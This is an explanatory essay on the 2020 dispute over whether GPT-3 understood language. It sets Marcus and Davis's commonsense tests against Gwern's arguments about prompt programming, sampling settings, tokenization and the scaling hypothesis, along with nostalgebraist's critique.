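# Gwern's 2020 rebuttals of GPT-3 skeptics, including Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis

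## What did Marcus and Davis test, and what did they conclude?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI announced it in May 2020, and people spent the following months arguing over whether it understood anything it wrote. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and founder of Robust.AI, thought it did not, as did Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on commonsense reasoning. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer usually known as Gwern, took the other side. He argued that many reported failures came from badly written prompts and that skeptics kept misjudging what larger models would do.

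Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* is dated May 28, 2020, and subscribers got it in the newsletter *May 2020 News*. "GPT-3 Creative Fiction", a collection of Gwern's samples from the model with advice on prompting, followed in June. Marcus and Davis published their article in MIT Technology Review on August 22, so neither essay began as an answer to it. Gwern kept editing both essays for years and later added the remarks about the August tests to "GPT-3 Creative Fiction".

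OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text, using a very large collection of writing that came mostly from the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives its size as 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is about 117 times the 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. A user types in a prompt, and the model returns a completion. It processes both as tokens, chunks of text that are often parts of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. A setting called temperature controls how the program chooses among them. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Few people could try GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, because OpenAI (2020) released it on June 11 as a private beta, with access by request.

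### The earlier essay on GPT-2

Marcus had published much of his argument before GPT-3 came out. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which appeared in the online magazine The Gradient in January 2020, he treated GPT-2 as a test of an old philosophical question. Empiricists in the tradition of John Locke think a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, while nativists, including Marcus, think it needs some structure from the start, such as a way of representing objects, space and causes. GPT-2 had almost no built-in knowledge or structure and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, so if it came to understand language, that would be strong evidence for empiricism.

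Marcus acknowledged that GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences and usually stayed on topic. When a prompt mentioned growing up in Athens, it wrote that the person spoke fluent Greek. It did worse with less famous places, writing that someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. It also wrote that two trophies on a table plus one more made five, and that four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies. Given that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, it continued that Peter hadn't known until tonight that Susan was a ghost. It wrote that someone who drank hydrochloric acid by the bottle would probably "get sick of it fast", in response to a prompt that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *My Bet* (2022).

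Marcus used the examples to dispute a claim by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had told The New Yorker that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that "prediction does not equal understanding", since people constantly understand sentences they would never have predicted. A reader who understands the sentence about the trophies is keeping track of trophies, which is different from guessing that a number comes next. Marcus called GPT-2 "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis, and so far it has failed", and concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

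### "GPT-3, Bloviator"

In their August article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis applied the same argument to the bigger model. They asked whether GPT-3 was an important step toward artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could reason broadly, as people do, without training for every task. "We doubt it," they wrote. They accepted that its prose was fluent and that it might have commercial uses. But they argued that its grasp of the world was so often badly wrong that nobody could trust its output, and they printed six failures as examples.

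They also had an explanation. GPT-3, they argued, learns how words go with other words and "nothing more", and it writes by stitching together variations on text it has already seen. If that is right, the failures are symptoms, and a larger helping of text will make the model more fluent without making it trustworthy. As evidence they pointed out that GPT-2 had shown the same weaknesses: "Adding a hundred times more input data has helped, but only a bit." (The hundredfold growth was really in the parameters. By the two writers' own figures the training text went from 40 gigabytes to 450, roughly an elevenfold increase.)

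OpenAI had already conceded much of this. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 sometimes contradicted itself or produced non sequiturs, and that it had special trouble with "common sense physics", such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. They also expected that scaling up pure text prediction would eventually hit limits and need help from other methods. So everyone in the dispute accepted that GPT-3 made silly mistakes. Marcus and Davis went further and argued that it made them because it had no model of the world at all, and that very little had improved.

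### How they ran the tests

Marcus and Davis did not have access to GPT-3 that summer, so a colleague who did, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. They had asked OpenAI for access repeatedly and called its delays a serious breach of scientific ethics, since journalists were getting access. Marcus later recalled, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), that OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, had promised them an invitation with special priority and then never followed up. By September 2020, OpenAI counted tens of thousands of applicants for its academic program and was prioritizing research on fairness and representation.

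Marcus and Davis published every result online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), and were unusually frank about where the prompts came from. They wrote deliberately hard questions and short unfinished stories in nine categories, ranging from biology to arithmetic. Then they tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped any prompt that got a reasonable answer and kept no record of the ones they dropped. Many of the prompts are about "you" because AI Dungeon works best in the second person. Gwern later objected that the game was a poor stand-in for the model.

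Summers-Stay ran nearly every surviving prompt twice, once at temperature 0 and once with the settings Summers-Stay preferred: a temperature of 0.7, a cutoff that excludes the least likely tokens, and a mild penalty on repetition. Marcus and Davis then graded the completions themselves. They counted a reasonable continuation as a success, a clearly unreasonable one as a failure, and anything nearly correct or barely possible as "flawed". *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) gives the number of distinct prompts as about 80. Across 157 runs, Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

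They did not split that total by setting, but the labels on their list make it possible:

| Setting | Runs | Successes | Flawed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 82 | 48 | 5 | 29 |
| Summers-Stay's settings | 75 | 23 | 11 | 41 |
| Total | 157 | 71 | 16 | 70 |

GPT-3 succeeded in 59% of the runs at temperature 0 and in 31% of the other runs. Counting reruns, 75 prompts were tried at both settings. Of these, 32 succeeded at only one setting, which was temperature 0 in 27 cases. At the more random setting, GPT-3 often wrote a sensible first sentence and then went wrong. In one story, a baker has to move a sack of potatoes to get at the flour. GPT-3 correctly had the baker move the potatoes, but then wrote that someone had stolen the butter.

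Much smaller changes to a prompt could matter too. One arithmetic problem was to find the size of a jury after 38 of 60 potential jurors were released. GPT-3 wrongly answered twelve and added a stray page number. Marcus and Davis then noticed an extra space at the end of the prompt, which had changed how the text divided into tokens. Without the space, GPT-3 gave the right answer, 22.

### Grape juice, a wrong turn and a dining table

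In the best-known example, someone pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks OK. The drinker sniffs it but can't smell anything because of a bad cold, and is very thirsty, so drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead" at temperature 0.

That first attempt mistakenly left out the word "juice" after "cranberry". With the typo fixed, the drinker died again, and GPT-3 added a moral about knowing what you are drinking. In one of two runs at Summers-Stay's settings, the drinker fell very ill a few days later. In the other, the juice tasted a little funny, and a brother's face took on an alarming look that the story didn't explain. Marcus and Davis marked all four as failures.

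Marcus and Davis gave two explanations of the error that don't quite agree. In their comment on the example, they wrote that GPT-3 "seems to assume that grape juice is a poison", even though the web has plenty of cranberry-grape recipes and Ocean Spray sells the mixture ready-made. Later in the article, they suggested that "You are now dead" tends to follow phrases like the ones about thirst and a blocked nose. If so, the response hardly depends on what the drink contains, and it need not reflect a false belief about grape juice.

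The neighboring tests support the second account. Summers-Stay also ran the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant instead of grape juice, and at temperature 0 the drinker ended up in hospital every time. Marcus and Davis scored those three runs as successes. But a program that ended every such story in disaster, whatever the ingredient, would have had the same three successes and the same failure on grape juice. At the other settings, the drinker took two gulps of cranberry juice with bleach and found that it tasted OK. Together, these runs are better evidence for Marcus and Davis than the one line they made famous, because they show the model both treating fruit juice as poison and treating poison as harmless.

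GPT-3's answer has some justification, because a writer would use details like the cold, the sniff and the absentminded pouring to set up a poisoning, and many people asked to finish the story would be tempted by that ending. Marcus and Davis found a longer wording that got the right answer, but they thought it changed nothing, since a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

Some of the successes are hard to dismiss. In one of the longest prompts, a hotel keeper gives walking directions to the bridge for Lobster Island and warns that anyone who reaches Gloucester, the town with the huge stone Masonic lodge, has gone too far. The walker gets lost in thought about a daughter at college, then looks up to see a granite building with the sign of a Masonic order. At temperature 0, GPT-3 continued that the walker was in Gloucester and had gone too far. It had to connect the sign with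 a landmark mentioned a paragraph earlier, and the landmark with the warning. GPT-3 also passed at the other settings, and Marcus and Davis called this one of the more impressive successes in the set. They left it out of the article, where all six examples were failures.

Two of the six failures printed in the article depended on the settings. In one, a host wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. At temperature 0, GPT-3 had the host remove the door, cut it in half with a table saw and take away the top half. Marcus and Davis spent a long paragraph listing what was wrong with that. At Summers-Stay's settings, the host had to take the table apart, which they graded a success. In the other, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. At Summers-Stay's settings, the story turned to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, and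 the article printed that version. At temperature 0, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which they also graded a success. Both successes were in the online list, but the article didn't mention them.

### What the sample can show

In one of GPT-3's completions, a person dies from drinking grape juice. That single example is enough to prove that GPT-3 could produce fluent nonsense about everyday things, however many prompts Marcus and Davis discarded.

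How common such failures were is another matter, and here Marcus and Davis were more careful than many people who have quoted them. They warned that their tests were neither representative nor systematic, called the totals "essentially meaningless", and firmly discouraged researchers from using the set to measure progress. (They did use the 2020 tally as a baseline themselves when they reran the prompts in 2022.)

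The biggest weakness is the missing record of discarded prompts. Suppose GPT-3 would have handled all of them correctly. If Marcus and Davis discarded 80 prompts and kept 80, the 45% failure rate among the kept prompts falls to about 22% of all the prompts they wrote. If they discarded 720, it falls to 4.5%. Nobody can say which figure is closer, and both would still describe prompts designed to make the model fail, which is not how most people use it. The comparison between the two settings is more reliable because they ran mostly the same prompts at both, but they ran each prompt only once at the random setting.

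The grading is also debatable. One story counted as a failure because a diner with no spoon asks to share a neighbor's, on the grounds that no one does this in a restaurant. Another counted as a success even though a baker finds a sparrow's nest on the flour sack and has to wait for the eggs to hatch. Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts and were the only judges, so a handful of calls like these could have gone the other way.

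The claim about progress has the weakest support. "Too little has changed" compares two models, but Marcus and Davis ran this set only on GPT-3. A few items came from Marcus's work on GPT-2, including a question about where someone's clothes are after a trip to the dry cleaner. GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes," which shows that an old failure persisted. But the set left out questions that AI Dungeon answered well, so it was bound to miss many of the old failures that had gone away.

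## Did better prompts turn GPT-3's failures into successes?

Better prompts often turned GPT-3's failures into successes, though how much this proves depends on how people found those prompts. In "GPT-3 Creative Fiction", Gwern wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." If GPT-3 answers a hard question correctly, and luck can't explain it, then it has some ability to work out or recall the answer, but a wrong answer may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the prompt failed to bring it out. Anyone who claims that GPT-3 can't do something therefore has to ask whether any prompt works.

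Arram Sabeti, another early user, argued the same in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020). Sabeti ran four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story, five times each. The quality of the output varied a good deal depending on whether the prompt mentioned an award or the website fanfiction.net.

GPT-3's training makes this plausible. It learned to continue every kind of text on the web, including jokes and bad fiction, and a short prompt could be the start of many of them. "How many eyes does a horse have?" could come from a biology quiz or a joke book. If GPT-3 responds with a knock-knock joke, Gwern advises rewriting the prompt. When he asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 kept switching to one-line reviews of famous novels, or to fan fiction with self-indulgent prefaces. It stopped doing this once he wrote the first two or three sentences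 of a parody himself.

Gwern called this prompt programming, because the wording of the prompt replaces the retraining that GPT-2 had required. A prompt that includes a few worked examples is called a few-shot prompt. GPT-3 often learns a new task from the examples alone, with no change to its parameters, and Gwern followed OpenAI in calling this meta-learning.

Gwern compared careless testers to a psychologist who gives an IQ test to an angry or bored child. A child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly get a top score by accident, so a low score means little. He also pointed out that a few people will agree to almost anything in a survey. About 4% may say that lizard people rule the earth, and some respondents report having had a fatal heart attack. Nobody concludes from such answers that these people can't think, because we know from the rest of their lives that they can, as we do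 with children. Whether GPT-3 could think was the question in dispute. The analogies explain how a capable system could fail a test, but they give no reason to believe that GPT-3 was such a system.

### Four common causes of error

Before concluding that a language model couldn't do a task, Gwern checked for four problems: a bad prompt, too little context, tokenization that hides individual letters, and noisy sampling. GPT-3's context held only 2,048 tokens, including its own completion. This limit ruled out long stories and restricted how many worked examples a user could supply.

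GPT-3 processes text as tokens, numbers that each stand for one of about 50,000 chunks, and never processes letters directly. The word "nine" is one chunk, while "70710" can be one chunk or several, depending on the text around it. Two words that rhyme may have no chunk in common. This makes tasks that depend on letters or digits much harder for GPT-3 than they look to a person. Gwern found that GPT-3 improved considerably at anagrams when he put a space between the letters, which exposes them to the model.

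Sampling at a high temperature makes GPT-3's output more random, which can improve a poem but cause errors in arithmetic. Gwern recommended a low temperature for questions with one right answer. Marcus and Davis's tests support this advice, since GPT-3 did better at temperature 0.

But temperature 0 has a weakness too, because the program can't go back when the most likely token leads to a bad answer. Suppose an answer can begin with one word at 60% probability or another at 40%, and the best continuation has a probability of 50% after the first word and 90% after the second. The complete answers then have probabilities of 30% and 36%, but temperature 0 returns the 30% answer every time.

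Best-of sampling is a way around this. The program generates several completions, say 20, and keeps the one with the highest total probability. Gwern found it very helpful for tricky questions. It often backfired with poems, because the text that GPT-3 rates most likely may be a repetitive loop or a famous poem it has memorized.

### Old GPT-2 failures on the new model

Some of the reruns cited against Marcus used questions that GPT-2 had failed. These mainly test the effect of a larger model, and they are evidence about prompting only where someone changed the wording. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, counted five to seven correct answers from GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one grades.

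A commenter in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, put several of Marcus's questions into a new story, in which the user talks to Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. GPT-3's Hawking replied that a person who drinks hydrochloric acid by the bottle will die, and that an anvil will crush the foot it lands on. But he also said that three plates with one cookie each made eight cookies. GPT-3 then wrote the user's next line, which corrected Hawking and gave the right answer, three.

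The commenter took the correction as a sign that GPT-3 "knows more than it often lets on" and concluded that Marcus was wrong. That reading is generous, since the transcript includes a wrong answer. The commenter had also changed both the model and the prompt, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from the Hawking prompt. According to the commenter, Gwern had already rerun Marcus's examples more thoroughly, with the same results. Gwern keeps his reruns of critics' examples on a companion page, "GPT-3 Nonfiction".

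### Adding commas

Questions that GPT-3 itself had failed are a cleaner test of prompting, because the model stays the same. In 2020 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti reported that GPT-3 could solve "x + 4 = 10" but answered 50000 instead of 60000 when given "x + 40000 = 100000". They gave this as an example of the limits of a system that works with statistical patterns, and advised people to do math with a phone app instead.

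Gwern rewrote the second equation as "x + 40,000 = 100,000", set a low temperature and used best-of sampling with 20 completions. GPT-3 correctly answered 60,000. Without the commas, it still got the answer wrong.

Gwern found the same with 34957 + 70764, a sum from Alan Turing's imagined conversation with a machine, which GPT-3 reliably failed. With commas in the numbers, a temperature of 0.15 and the best of 20 completions, GPT-3 rewrote the sum with dollar signs and gave the right total, $105,721. Gwern also looked at the probabilities behind the answers. Without commas, GPT-3 assigned the numbers in the sum very low probabilities and gave no total a high probability. Adding commas made both the numbers and the answers much more likely.

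The token explanation fits this well, because commas break a long number into groups of at most three digits, which GPT-3 receives in a consistent form, while a long unbroken number can be split in unpredictable places. Gwern also suggested that commas might help because GPT-3 learned most of its arithmetic from financial writing, where numbers have commas and are often sums of other numbers. The reruns don't show which explanation is right, and each covers only one problem. But another user, Matt Brockman, tested thousands of sums of different sizes and found that commas improved GPT-3's accuracy several-fold and that dollar signs helped a little more.

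Better wording helped on some standard benchmarks as well. In one, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored slightly below chance with Brown and colleagues' prompt and over 70% with a better one. The best system at the time scored about 85%. In 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell found that OpenAI had also underestimated how well GPT-3 translated from French. A prompt with ten worked examples did worse than one with no examples and just the labels "French:" and "English:", apparently because GPT-3 treated the examples as a story to continue.

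Floridi and Chiriatti's practical advice still holds, because a calculator is a better way to subtract 40,000 from 100,000 than using GPT-3 with commas, a low temperature and 20 attempts. Their example is much weaker as evidence of what GPT-3 could not do.

### The complaint about AI Dungeon

Gwern distrusted AI Dungeon, the game that Marcus and Davis used to choose their prompts, for several reasons. Its makers had trained their model further on text adventures. The game cut completions short, blocked certain tokens and used only about the last 1,000 tokens of a session. Players could not use best-of sampling and did not control the whole prompt. According to an August 19, 2020 note in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, the first reply in the game's custom mode came from GPT-2. Gwern said this was meant to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3.

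As a cautionary tale about testing GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, Gwern pointed out that when Summers-Stay took the questions the game had failed and ran them on GPT-3 itself, "it solved half of them!" That is roughly right, but the use of AI Dungeon doesn't explain the other half, because every failure that Marcus and Davis published came from GPT-3 itself.

The comparison also makes AI Dungeon look worse than it may have been. The game chose its tokens partly at random, so a prompt that failed once might have succeeded on a second try in the same game. Prompts picked because they failed will tend to do better on the next run even if the model hasn't changed. If some of the replies that Marcus and Davis saw while choosing prompts came from GPT-2, part of the improvement was due to the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

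Gwern's harshest remarks about the game date from 2021. Its quality had dropped sharply that March, and in May a user found that the text adventures it was trained on were badly written and full of abusive material. That text may have affected the version Marcus and Davis used, but the March drop came too late to affect it.

### Parity and rhyme

Gwern also published failures that he couldn't fix. One was parity, the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. He gave GPT-3 more and more worked examples, but it kept assigning almost exactly 50% to each answer. An answer in *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, another LessWrong discussion, reports the same even split when the digits were separated by spaces. GPT-3 generally just copied the previous line.

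The same answer suggested writing the calculation in steps. Another user then invented a notation for working through the digits in pairs and reported that GPT-3 followed it with only occasional mistakes. So even this carefully checked failure depended partly on the prompt.

Working in steps helps because GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It can't do a long calculation if it has to answer immediately, but if it writes down intermediate results, it can use them in the next step. Users had already discovered this in 2020. One got GPT-3 to solve a math problem by turning the problem into a conversation with Holo, an anime character.

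Asking for step-by-step reasoning later became standard, and developers now train models to do it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues used parity to study mathematically why this training works when long worked solutions are rare among the examples. But when Davis added "Let's think step by step" to a question about a dead cow in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), it didn't help GPT-3. Davis ran the experiments at a temperature of 0.7, higher than Gwern advised for questions with a right answer, and acknowledged that the published examples were "somewhat cherry-picked for failure".

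Rhyme was harder to fix with prompts. Gwern tried spelling out the sounds in the International Phonetic Alphabet, at the ends of lines and within them, but nothing made GPT-3 rhyme fluently. Other users tried hard, some to prove him wrong, but got only familiar rhymes that GPT-3 had memorized. Gwern concluded that no prompt would work, because encoding the training text as tokens had removed the sounds of words.

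Here Gwern claims that GPT-3 lacks an ability, which sampling can't prove according to his own slogan. But he had more evidence than failed samples. The token explanation also predicted that GPT-3 would do badly at anagrams and improve when he spaced out the letters, and both predictions were right. Marcus and Davis also had an explanation for the failures they found, but "no model of the world" is much less useful for predicting which questions GPT-3 will get right.

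### Trying again until it works

An obvious objection to these reruns is that a person who knows the answer can keep trying until GPT-3 gives it. If GPT-3 gives the right answer 10% of the time, someone who generates 20 completions has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3*, a forum post on this problem, points out that users also trim the text and share only the interesting transcripts.

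Some enthusiasts did just that. One told GPT-3 that all blargs are schminky but not all schminkies are blarg, and got a pair of joke definitions that more or less fit. Further tries gave "a bunch of nonsense", and the user still concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic. Another asked AI Dungeon 20 times how many cookies there were on four plates of two. The best reply was "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8." (Someone else presented the question as Exercise 11 in a textbook, and the game replied that there were eight cookies.)

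Gwern's standard also makes it nearly impossible to show that a model can't do something, because a skeptic who has tried a thousand prompts can always be told to try another. In practice, Gwern made the more reasonable request that critics try several approaches, check the settings and look at where the completions went wrong. Marcus and Davis did some of this by running most prompts at two settings and publishing all the results.

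Even where GPT-3 has an ability, a user may not be able to rely on it. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes the economist Gary Smith, who asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. It said yes twice and no once, and once replied, "That depends. Do you have a TV?" The "no" is correct, but it is little evidence that GPT-3 knew the answer, since four coin flips would produce at least one correct answer 94% of the time. Someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't have told which reply was right. This was much of what Marcus and Davis meant when they wrote that nobody could trust GPT-3's output, and finding a better prompt afterward doesn't answer that objection.

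There are good replies to the charge of cherry-picking, however. Best-of sampling picks a completion by the model's own probabilities, so the user's knowledge of the answer doesn't affect the choice. It still differs from taking a single sample, as a commenter on the forum post noted, and testers should report which one they used. Token probabilities are more informative because they show how much weight GPT-3 gives to each answer without rerolling. They can also support a skeptic's case, as they did with parity.

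A third check is to keep one prompt and try it on new questions. A LessWrong user had claimed that GPT-3 could often spot nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsensical questions with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that it was only detecting unusual questions, so he tested whether it would also reject unusual questions that made sense. Most of the famous reruns were never tested this way. Brockman's comma test came much closer, and its thousands of sums are better evidence for Gwern's view than any single corrected failure.

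## Why did Gwern think scale would prove the skeptics wrong?

Rewriting a prompt can only bring out what GPT-3 can already do. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen went further and argued that most of the remaining failures would go away in larger networks trained in much the same way. Marcus and Davis expected more text to make a model more fluent without giving it any grasp of the world, but Gwern thought a network can't keep getting better at predicting text unless it acquires such a grasp.

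Gwern (2020) reported in *July 2020 News* having "considerably expanded" the essay, and it kept growing after that. Some remarks date from October and December 2020, and an appendix on whether models can act as agents discusses work from 2022.

### From spelling to reasoning

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Gwern explained it in bits per character, where one bit is the information needed to pick between two equally likely options. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character, because a character stored as one byte can take 256 values. Training lowers the loss in stages. The numbers below are Gwern's rough illustrations, based on watching small networks learn.

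| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | About 5 |
| Words and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words appear near each other | Just under 3 |
| Enough word order for sentences to make sense | About 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| What a human reader knows | About 0.7 |

A model improves quickly early in training because every line of text has examples of spelling. What it learns later comes up less often and reduces its error by less. For example, a model might have to choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream. Guessing at random adds one bit of error, and the sentence has 73 characters, so always getting the pronoun right improves the model by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern estimates that keeping track over ten sentences of whether someone is alive or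 dead improves it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

Gwern (2022) later wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that a model memorizes a huge number of facts before it learns to reason, because facts lower the loss a lot and reasoning helps only occasionally. Once the model has used up these easy gains, it still has to learn about cause and effect, other people's motives, and whether ice cream melts in a freezer. Gwern concluded that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction."

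Gwern first imagines a model whose average loss is as low as a person's, then asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicts every string as well as a person does. The second condition is much stronger, because a model could match the human average by remembering far more names and quotations than any person while still reasoning worse. Low average loss is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the essay suggests, although the argument still works for a model that predicts perfectly.

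### Why memorizing stops paying

A network might never learn to reason, even if reasoning would lower its loss. "Neural nets are lazy," Gwern wrote, and they memorize whenever that is enough. But he argued that large networks trained on varied data run out of such shortcuts.

A network learning addition could store the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit ones. Gwern guessed that a general method for adding would take up as much space in a network as tens of thousands of stored sums. Beyond that point, the general method takes less space to predict the same text, and training should favor it if there are enough examples. He pictured a big network as a collection of many smaller ones whose errors average out, which favors simple solutions, but he acknowledged that researchers were still debating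 why large networks generalize.

He also had examples from outside language. In video games with computer-generated levels, programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others. Programs trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Gwern used the phrase "blessings of scale" for this pattern, in which problems with neural networks disappear as the networks and their training data grow.

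Meta-learning was his main example from GPT-3. Training text is full of lists, translations and question-and-answer pages that repeat the same small task several times in a row. A model that can work out the task from the first few items will predict the rest better. OpenAI had not designed GPT-3's network to do this. Brown and colleagues found that larger models often gained more from worked examples. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

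Those results fit Gwern's account but don't prove it. Brown and colleagues used the term "meta-learning" for any such improvement, whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training. Gwern took the results as evidence that GPT-3 had learned how to learn.

### Two versions of the hypothesis

According to what Gwern called the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have a simple network design that works for many kinds of data and can grow, they only have to train ever larger versions of it. More sophisticated behavior would then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern attributed this view to Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI.

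Gwern attributed a weak version of the scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and particularly to its co-founder Demis Hassabis. On this view, general intelligence needs the right set of algorithms, roughly like the different parts of a brain, and researchers will have to invent them one by one. Each may need enormous computing power, but scale can't replace invention. Gwern inferred this from how DeepMind worked, prefaced it with "as far as I can tell", and was unsure whether Shane Legg, another co-founder, agreed.

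GPT-3 supported the strong version more than the weak one, since meta-learning had emerged without anyone inventing a module for it. But it didn't rule out the weak version, because a language model could be one of the pieces. Gwern said that GPT was "not the whole picture, but a big part" of general intelligence.

Gwern himself had been highly skeptical of scaling when he became interested in AI in 2004, and shortly before GPT-3 he still expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters. The argument from prediction had never convinced him by itself. It reminded him of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. Learning to reason might take more text than exists or an entirely different kind of network, or the model might keep absorbing facts forever without learning to reason. His answer to these doubts was that GPT-3 had worked.

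### What the loss figures show

Brown and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss of their models:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the computing used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second, kept up for a day.) Because the exponent is small, ten times more computing lowers the loss by only about 10%. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more would lower the loss to 1.24, a drop of 28%.

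Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and wrote that GPT-3 had "halved" it, but he was mistakenly comparing figures in different units. He got 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain.) Brown and colleagues' formula follows earlier work at OpenAI by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who used natural logarithms. In those units GPT-2's loss was 2.30, so GPT-3's loss of 1.73 was about a quarter lower.

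A rough check supports this. OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, close to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, using about 27 petaflop/s-days of compute. The formula gives this version a loss of 2.19. If the loss is in natural-log units, that is a perplexity of about 9, near GPT-2's 10. If it is in base-2 units, the perplexity would be 4.6, which is implausibly good for a model of that size. The comparison is only approximate because OpenAI measured the two models on different text.

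The correction helps Gwern's case for larger models. He asked what another 30% drop might bring if a 50% drop had brought so much. If GPT-3's new abilities came with a drop of only 25%, another 28% drop would be slightly bigger than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

Gwern made a similar mistake when estimating the computing needed for human-level prediction. He guessed from a few benchmarks, mostly perplexity figures, that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human. He then halved the loss, to 0.86, which he calculated would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing. But halving perplexity only subtracts 0.69 from the loss, so the target should be 1.04, which takes about 42,000 times the computing. Neither figure deserves much trust, because the human scores were sketchy and Gwern called his own extrapolation irresponsible. He also linked to a chart in which Kaplan and colleagues' equations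 contradict each other at sizes far beyond any they tested, so the trend has to change somewhere.

More importantly, the formula predicts only loss. Gwern answered "I don't know" to his own question about what future models would learn as their loss fell.

### Would models improve fast enough to matter?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who had used every GPT model since the smallest GPT-2 and ran a Tumblr bot on several of them, mainly criticized that gap. Scott Alexander discussed both writers' comments in a June 2020 post, which became Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020). He called both writers smart and said he broadly trusted them on AI.

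In May 2020, nostalgebraist called GPT-3 "a disappointing paper", arguing that the model was a bigger GPT-2 and that nobody had shown what the worked examples in its prompts were doing. OpenAI gave GPT-3 up to 50 solved problems before each arithmetic question. If the model could already add, the fiftieth example should hardly help. nostalgebraist proposed testing it on a made-up arithmetic in which the symbols mean something else, which it should also be able to do if it was working out the rules from the examples.

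A longer post, nostalgebraist's *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), answered Gwern directly. It divides the case for scaling into four steps:

1. More computing and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models become smarter fast enough along the way to matter.

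The post accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. Somebody will build a noticeably smarter model if it takes ten times more computing, but nobody will if the abilities that matter all depend on the last small reduction in loss. Gwern's evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had measured this properly.

On most of the standard tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had retrained for each task. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than these results showed, or the extra size had added very little. Like Gwern, nostalgebraist thought that testing a model with prompts badly understates its ability. But larger models are also better at inferring the task from a prompt, so such tests can overstate how much ability they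 have gained.

OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters identified every president as George Washington. When nostalgebraist gave the small GPT-2 models a plain list of presidents with dates, the right name was often among their top ten predictions for the next line. The small models already contained some of the knowledge, and the larger ones were just more reliable.

The way models learn is another reason to expect gradual change. Raising the probability of the right word from 1% to 2% lowers the loss as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards broad competence before excellence in any one area. According to nostalgebraist, larger models go longer before saying something absurd, but the absurdities are just as bad. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing.

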